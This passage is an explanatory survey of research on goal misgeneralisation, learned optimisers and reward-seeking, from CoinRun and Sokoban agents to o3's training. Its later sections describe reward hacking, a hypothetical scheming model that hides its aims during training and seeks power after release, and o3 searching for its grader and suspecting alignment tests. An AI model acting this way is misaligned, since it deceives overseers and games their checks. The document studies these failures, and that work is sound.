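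The agents had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin. An agent that used the critic's estimates to plan its route would have stopped at the wall or turned back.

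"Go right" therefore looks more like a habit of moving in one direction, combined with skill at getting past obstacles, than like the pursuit of an outcome. There is no state in which going right is complete. In another of the experiments, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. That agent is a better candidate for having a goal, because it had to find its way to the corner through mazes it had never seen. A devaluation test would be stronger evidence, but it would require a way to make the corner unattractive to the agent without retraining it to go elsewhere.

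Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation deals with a different distinction, between pursuing the wrong goal and failing to do anything sensible. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is that it was a *device*, *d*, which follows a fixed rule without any goal. Each explanation gets a score:

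*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

For each candidate goal, the first sum multiplies η, the goal's prior probability, by the probability that an agent with that goal would take this path. The second sum does the same for devices. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if the policy gets low reward in the new conditions but the agent explanation still fits its paths better, on average, than the device explanation.

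They tested this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy always took the shortest path to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that it was an agent. Another policy wandered at random until it reached its one memorised route, then followed it. The method gave about a 7 per cent probability that this policy was an agent.

The method separates these cases well, but its result depends on which rules count as devices. Here, a device could react only to the kind of square in front of it. A device that also had access to its coordinates could have followed a list of directions, one for each square, and reached the same corner from anywhere. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun agents. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*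 adds that they never specify how low the reward has to be.

Shah and colleagues define such failures without requiring a goal inside the network. The agent must behave as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and it must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do the task well. Their main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always went in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the guide from one penalty to the next, even though the penalties were visible to it. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so competence made the result worse. This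 is a reason to worry about such failures whether the agent has learned a goal or a habit.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young tried to predict how an agent would behave in new conditions from its training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve trained on only one object, and the other 96 went on to train on a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 mazes that contained two objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen. Training had not determined what the agents should do there, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. With these scores, they could correctly predict which object the agent would choose more often for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

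Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young's model of this resembles theories of how animals learn associations. Suppose training continues until the features of the target object are worth 10 in total, and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that trains on red crosses will come to value red and crosses at 5 each. If it then trains on red diamonds, red already contributes 5, so training splits the remaining 5 equally between red and diamonds. This brings red to 7.5 and diamonds to 2.5, while crosses stay at 5. The agent would now prefer a red cross, worth 12.5, to the red diamond it trained on last, worth 10. If it had trained only on red diamonds, it would have valued diamonds at 5 instead of 2.5.

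The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to an enlarged set of 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real effect but explained little of the variation. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, and nobody has shown that such a simple model would work for language models, which companies also train in several stages.

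### Preventing the wrong goal

A small share of varied levels, such as the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun, is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied how often training included levels in which the intended goal and the proxy required different behaviour. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels were of this kind. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

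They also prove that rare examples can fail to correct an agent's goal. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, and an agent that always goes to the corner gets nothing in those levels. It still earns 99 per cent of the possible reward overall. If training stops once a policy is within 2 per cent of the best average reward, it may stop with this one.

Their alternative is to minimise the worst regret instead of maximising average reward. A second program, the *adversary*, looks for levels with the highest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner scores almost as well as possible on average but gets nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more such levels until the agent learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent close to minimising its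 worst regret also gets close to the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels and recognise them. With all the adversarial methods, agents learned the intended goal in the corner maze when 1 per cent of levels distinguished it from the proxy. The best method worked at every nonzero rate tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score in each level. Without this program, it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, and in keys and chests it then did worse than ordinary training. If no training level distinguished the goals, the adversary could help only by creating one. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the unusual levels. If the reward were faulty there, as in the boat's lagoon, extra training on those levels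 could strengthen the wrong behaviour.

Another approach is to let the agent keep learning after conditions change. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved and came to seek the coin, even though it received no rewards in those levels. This approach requires access to the new conditions before a mistake becomes harmful.

Reading a policy can sometimes reveal a wrong goal without a new test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies, which choose each move by checking a series of simple conditions that a person can follow. In one environment, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved it, but its conditions showed that it had learned that particular layout and not how to find the goal. The networks that played CoinRun and CoastRunners cannot be read this way,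 so finding out what they represent requires experiments on their internal activity.

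## A puzzle-solving network that plans: looking for goals inside

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. They gave it no model of the game to plan with, but it played so well that they argued it had learned to plan anyway. Other researchers have since looked inside networks of this design, found their plans and changed them. These results bear on a worry, also dating from 2019, that training might produce a system with its own objective.

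### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that earn a high score. The trained network may just be a set of good reactions. If it also searches, it is a *learned optimiser*, or *mesa-optimiser*, a word coined as the opposite of "meta-optimiser".

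The *base objective* is the measure used to train the network, such as reward, and the *mesa-objective* is what the network itself uses to choose between options. Developers specify only the base objective, so the mesa-objective can differ from it. For example, a network rewarded for reaching doors that were always red in training might learn to search for routes to red things. The CoinRun agents made a similar mistake, but seemingly from a habit of going right rather than from search. A system that searches could be more dangerous, because it could pursue the wrong goal in ways that training had never rewarded.

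Hubinger and colleagues also describe a *behavioural objective*, the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has one, though it may be only the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

They expect varied tasks to favour learned optimisers, and illustrate this with a simple model. It measures effort in *bits*, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a different strategy. A network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits to produce. Training has to spread its remaining effort over all the kinds of task, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever task it faces. The effort that goes into each task is therefore

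(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose each bit of search uses up 20 bits of training. With 10 kinds of task, adding a bit of search takes 2 bits of tuning away from each task and gives back only 1, so ready-made reactions work better. With 100 kinds of task, it takes away only 0.2 bits and still gives back 1, so search works better.

A preference for simple solutions may also favour search, because a procedure that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory helps too, because it lets a network continue a calculation from one step to the next. A limit on computing time, however, favours ready-made reactions over search. Training that improves a network by small steps may also never arrive at a search procedure if a partly formed one is useless. The Sokoban network had several of the conditions that favour search. It trained on 900,000 different levels,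 had a memory, and applied the same connections at every square of the board.

### Finding and editing the plans

Each level is an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The network loses 0.1 points for every step. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing. Before each move, its three layers process the board three times. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square.

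A network could still play well through a large collection of reactions, without planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that the network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they used *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict some fact from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 weights, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did much worse.

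Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board and found that these formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. If a direct route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. These replacements, seen in individual examples, are the researchers' main evidence that the network evaluates plans.

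A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns.

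| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits also changed the routes the probes detected elsewhere on the board, which suggests that the network had replanned around the edits.

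### Time to think

If the network improves its plans step by step, extra time should help. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more rounds of processing. With each round, its plan matched its later moves more closely. They also tested copies saved during training and found that the network began to benefit from extra time as its plans became readable.

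In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Six steps of thinking time raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without this extra time, it failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in those it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

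Before a push that it couldn't undo, the network sometimes gained extra time to compute by walking in a circle back to where it started, even though every step reduced its score. Its plans changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, though someone who saw only the moves might well have thought it was lost. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network that could also stand still for a slightly smaller penalty, it spent more of this extra time standing still, but the total extra time stayed the same.

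### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. They looked at the network's 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number stands for a future move. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. The network builds a route as follows:

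1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its connections extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that has run into a wall and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
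4. Where two routes would push the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

The network represents its moves for roughly the next ten steps in separate channels from its later moves, so it can plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this description by altering the network. When they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. In one level, they turned the negative numbers at a wall into positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to a size of 15 by 15, because its routes faded as they grew longer. When they made the connections that carry the routes 20 per cent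 stronger, it solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

Four other separately trained networks had developed the same main parts. The description still doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### A goal or only a route

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser and that its objective differs slightly from its reward. Each step subtracts 0.1 points from the reward, so a short route scores higher than a long one. But the numbers in the network's path channels do not reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the short route because it extends all its routes at the same speed, so the short one connects a box to a target sooner.

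To separate the two, they built a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route, and set the network's memory so that each route was two squares short of complete. The network took the 13-step route. When the 13-step route had three squares left to fill and the 7-step route had two, it took the 7-step route.

The network took whichever route first connected with enough strength. An observer of its ordinary play would have inferred that it was trying to save steps, because connecting early is a proxy for being short, just as light was a proxy for safety among the plankton. The mismatch is harmless here, but nobody could have found it by watching the network solve ordinary levels.

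The network less clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. It does generate alternative routes and discard some of them. But in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not choose between plans by comparing their values. In the 2025 account, the strength of a route's activity takes the place of such a value. This strength depends partly on how the route grew and partly on a built-in bias that breaks ties between directions.

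The network represents its routes, and several channels represent where the targets are. Its preference for putting boxes on targets seems to lie in the fixed connections that start a route at every target. So the evidence that it represents routes is very strong, but the evidence that it represents a goal is weaker. A devaluation test would help to show whether it does. If boxes on one of the four targets no longer earned a reward, a system that represented each target's value could stop using that target as soon as someone updated the value. The Sokoban network would probably need more training to do this, although it can plan around a wall that appears partway through a level. In Perez and Dickinson's terms, it has something like beliefs about what its pushes will do, but a desire that it can't revise.

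### A score for pursuing a goal

Few systems' internals are as easy to analyse as the Sokoban network's, so some researchers measure goals from behaviour instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula, under which a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps us predict what it does.

First, one writes the candidate goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Next, one imagines a range of agents that pursue this goal with different degrees of skill, from none to perfect. Each agent is otherwise as random as possible, so that the comparison assumes nothing else about it. One then finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system's choices, and subtracts how well pure guessing would have predicted them. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, and the result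 is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a single choice among *n* options, it is

max<sub>β</sub> E[log₂ π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here *a* is the option the real system chose, and π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) is the probability that an imaginary agent with skill β would have chosen it. This probability is proportional to e<sup>β*U*(*a*)</sup>, where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of the option. E is the average over the real system's choices.

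Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best predictor is an imaginary agent that also goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, which requires a β of about 1.1. Its average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Guessing scores log₂ ½, or −1, so the difference is 0.53 bits.

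| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time gets the same score as one that seeks it equally often, because both behaviours are equally far from random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give cases of avoidance a negative score. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. Scores add up over a series of choices, so a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

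Easy goals provide less evidence that a policy is goal-directed. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best possible policy each time. Its goal-directedness score, measured against that goal, fell because more policies would reach the larger goal anyway. The score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal described it better.

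The score depends on which outcomes one measures. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. If the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions tested. In CoinRun's training levels, a policy that always ran to the end would have scored well for reaching the coin, because the coin was always there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would still predict behaviour after conditions changed, but they leave developing a test for this to later work.

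### Objections to measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It objects both to scores based on behaviour and to the search for goals inside a system.

A goal that is out of reach can be impossible to detect from behavior. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The same is true if the mouse wants to end up in a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is zero whenever a system's choices can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence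 and say explicitly that a lack of evidence doesn't establish a lack of goals. Testing the mouse in a maze with cheese avoids the problem. Similarly, a salmon heading for a dried-up stream would score zero, but not if it were also tested in years when the stream was flowing.

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now or to have something for later. We can always add another detail, and no list of experiments will cover them all. But many of these descriptions imply different behavior. Replacing the cheese with a yellow block would help distinguish wanting cheese from wanting something yellow, much as the yellow gem and the red line did for one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. If two descriptions imply the same behavior in every situation that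 matters to us, we may not need to choose between them.

Other agents complicate the calculation. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit on measuring the goals of AI systems that deal with people and with each other, but it doesn't show that there are no goals to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the problem may be with the model.

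Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking inside a system for its goals because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, so it can be hard to recognise a goal from the raw settings of an unfamiliar network. But Bush and colleagues interpreted a network's activity while it was playing, then checked their interpretation by changing the network's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows it, and measurements inside her head could at best show how she thinks of her destination.

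Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a particular model fits a system, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents. They are right that the score depends on the outcomes, situations and comparison that someone chose, as well as on the mouse. But once those choices are fixed, two laboratories should get the same score, and the mouse's later behaviour can prove it wrong, which makes it objective in Dennett's sense. Simulations also depend on such choices, because someone has to decide which situations to simulate and what counts as persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions, which is a more defensible position than their paper's title suggests.

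### What a language model believes about the maze

A system may also fail to reach its goal because it is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines this possibility in GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

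When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short paths, the model took the one past the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. If so, it resembles the agent that collected more keys than it could use, except that its association came from text.

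The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids. An average of 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

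That figure warrants some caution because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5.

The probes also found some traces of plans. They predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activity recorded just after it had reasoned in words, compared with 42 per cent from activity before it reasoned. Activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting the next five moves in a row, but even then the probes got all five right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

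Changing the model's behaviour was harder than in Sokoban. The researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the player was somewhere else. This affected its choice of move only when they changed every layer at once, at particular points in the text. So there is much less evidence than in Sokoban that the model uses what the probes found.

### Willingness and ability

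A model may also fail because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate this from a lack of ability by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out what is achievable, Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate how tall a tower it would build if it chose blocks using estimates with errors of that size.

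Suppose random pairs of blocks give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring ability should allow 16.8 cm. If its towers average 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random pairs out of an expected 1.8 cm, so it scores 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

Most of the models tested, all current in early 2025, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text the models had to track did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it up to its full ability, and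 telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The models ranked similarly across four tasks, and the ranking mostly matched how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This supports the idea that the score measures something general about a model, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The method assumes that a model tries its best on the small tasks and understands how they fit together. If it held back on the small tasks too, its ability would seem lower and its score would be too high.

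Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, and either would be a reason to stop measuring early. A model with a low score might therefore be pursuing another goal effectively. One could check this by varying how much effort and text a measurement requires, for example by letting the model request 20 measurements with one short command. If it then used all 20 and built better towers, it had probably been saving effort or text rather than ignoring the tower's height.

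## OpenAI's o3 in training: does a model come to pursue its reward?

If a coding model is trying to please whatever grades it, its goal is something close to the reward itself. Textbooks often describe every reinforcement learning agent as pursuing reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that this description is mistaken. Four years later, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model comes to pursue its reward, using copies of OpenAI's language model o3 saved during training.

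### Turner's argument

Turner argues that reward in policy gradient training strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by pressing a button that delivers reward each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is responding to rubbish and bins while the robot works, so training strengthens those responses. The robot may later become clever enough to work out that the button delivers reward and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no particular reason to expect it to do so, because nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would reinforce pressing, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins could foresee that it would end up neglecting the rubbish.

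Turner disputes the common argument that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that natural selection favoured genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward arrives exactly when rubbish enters the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin scores as well as one that wants reward.

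Mathematical proofs also show that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume a learner that explores far more thoroughly than any real one could. Such a learner would eventually take an extremely rewarding drug even if it had to cross the world for it, whereas a person who has never tried the drug can stay away from it. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so the proofs are a poor guide to what goals a real robot will develop.

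Turner expected intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, as people care about pleasure, but not above all else. He later added that he had been writing about model-free policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models.

### Planners, and models that know about training

One reply to Turner is that reward looks much more like a goal in agents that plan. A model-based learner, such as the one that avoided the spoiled sugar in the maze, chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that by definition chooses whatever leads to the most reward. Some critics extend the point to any highly capable agent, because such agents will surely plan. But people plan too, and most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a lifetime of pleasure, and some die for those they love. The critics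 answer that people do pursue reward but are bad at estimating it, and that better reasoners would pursue it more consistently.

An agent that plans will pursue whatever it predicts to be rewarding, but this can be a proxy. If the cleaning robot predicts reward from the amount of rubbish in the bin, its best plan is to fill the bin. If it predicts reward from whether the button is down, its best plan may be to press the button. Both predictions would have been perfectly accurate during training.

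The other reply is more serious for language models. Turner's robot knew nothing about reward when its training began, but a language model has already read about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that chase reward. Some of its early reasoning may therefore be about the grader, and if this reasoning leads to answers that score well, training will strengthen it. Training on varied tasks may strengthen it further, because practice at one task, such as solving mazes or writing poems, mainly improves performance at that task, while thinking about what the grader will reward can help with all of them.

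Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. But he denies that the spread of reward hacking has proved him wrong. A coding model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it need not be pursuing the number that the training process calculates from them. Turner's claim was about systems that pursue this number for its own sake and would, for example, alter the program that calculates it. He points out that when researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards altering that program, it hardly ever did so in about 33,000 trials. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that both tries to influence the reward signal itself and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing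 the task to finishing the task without reward.

### Different motives, same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explained in 2025 why a model's training record can't settle what it wants. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, they imagine a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. Some of the tests are faulty, so the highest reward goes to programs that satisfy the faulty tests too. Three very different kinds of motive could lead a model to write such programs:

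| Motive | Why the model satisfies a faulty test | If developers openly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passing raises its reward | It takes the reward | Hard to predict; it may act as if it were still in training |
| A long-term aim that requires influence after release ("scheming") | A high score helps it to be released with its aim intact | It probably declines, to avoid giving itself away | It tries to gain power |
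| A mixture of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the second model | It wants tests to pass | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture; perhaps much the same as in training |

A model that only wanted to write what its developers intended would earn less reward than any of these, because it would fail the faulty tests. Mallen and Shlegeris do not conclude that such a model is impossible. Many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, and stay closer to the human writing they first learned from.

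One general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than dozens of narrow ones, and it still works on unfamiliar tasks, but narrow motives require less reasoning. There are far more possible long-term aims than varieties of reward-seeking, which might make scheming more likely. One reader objected that counting the possibilities doesn't tell us which is more likely unless we know how readily a network learns each one.

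Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several kinds of reward-seeking: wanting a high reward for the current task, wanting each action to be strongly reinforced, and wanting to be released whatever the reward. Developers could probably catch the first kind early with an "honest test", in which they openly offer the model reward for bad behaviour. A model that wanted to be released would have good reason to turn the offer down.

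These differences matter most when a model becomes more capable. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of a model that cheats on tests. If it cheats because it wants reward, a more powerful version might look for new ways to get it, including manipulating people. If it has only a collection of motives tuned to its training tasks, it is unlikely to pursue strategies unlike anything in training. The post acknowledges that this kind of analysis leaves out what AI systems might come to want by reflecting on their own motives, which could matter more than training.

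Training can also change a model's beliefs rather than its goals. A model that loses reward by ignoring a faulty test may come to believe that its developers wanted it to pass the test. To check whether this had happened, someone would have to convince the model that its developers did not want this, and see whether it stopped trying to pass.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

o3 reasons in writing before it answers, so one way to investigate whether it pursues its reward is to read that reasoning. In a report OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of o3's training that aimed only to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They found that the model reasoned more and more about how someone might score or monitor its work. They call this *metagaming*, after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the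 game. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was probably facing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training had included no alignment tasks. The model also searched its files more often for a program that might be grading it. The increase appeared even on tests where the model's reasoning had not become longer.

This reasoning was hard to interpret. The model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was judging it, and it alternated between describing its situation as training and as an evaluation. It reasoned like this before both good and bad behaviour, and OpenAI found that the reasoning did not explain why it misbehaved. A model that writes about getting "higher reward" may just mean doing the job well, or it may be repeating how people write about AI. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without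 writing it down.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked instead what a model would do if it believed something different about its grader. A model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem with their CoinRun agents and solved it by moving the coin. The equivalent here is to make what the model thinks the grader rewards differ from what it thinks other people want.

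Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor way to check whether a model pursues reward, because capable models suspect they are being tested. In one of the paper's examples, a model chose what users wanted because it expected the graders to reward that choice, and a reward-seeker that reasons this way looks well behaved.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, manuals and company memos, written as though a false claim were true. The documents described what the grader or someone else preferred, but not how AI systems responded, because the model might have copied the response.

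Changing one belief is not enough to show what a model is pursuing. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language, and starts using them in place of ordinary loops. It may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. It used them because it assumed the leadership would want to obey the law.

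The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

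A rate already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much closer to that limit, so for most comparisons the researchers converted each rate to *log-odds*, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)), before subtracting. In the example this gives 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. On this scale a rise from 90 to 99 per cent is larger than a rise from 50 to 80.

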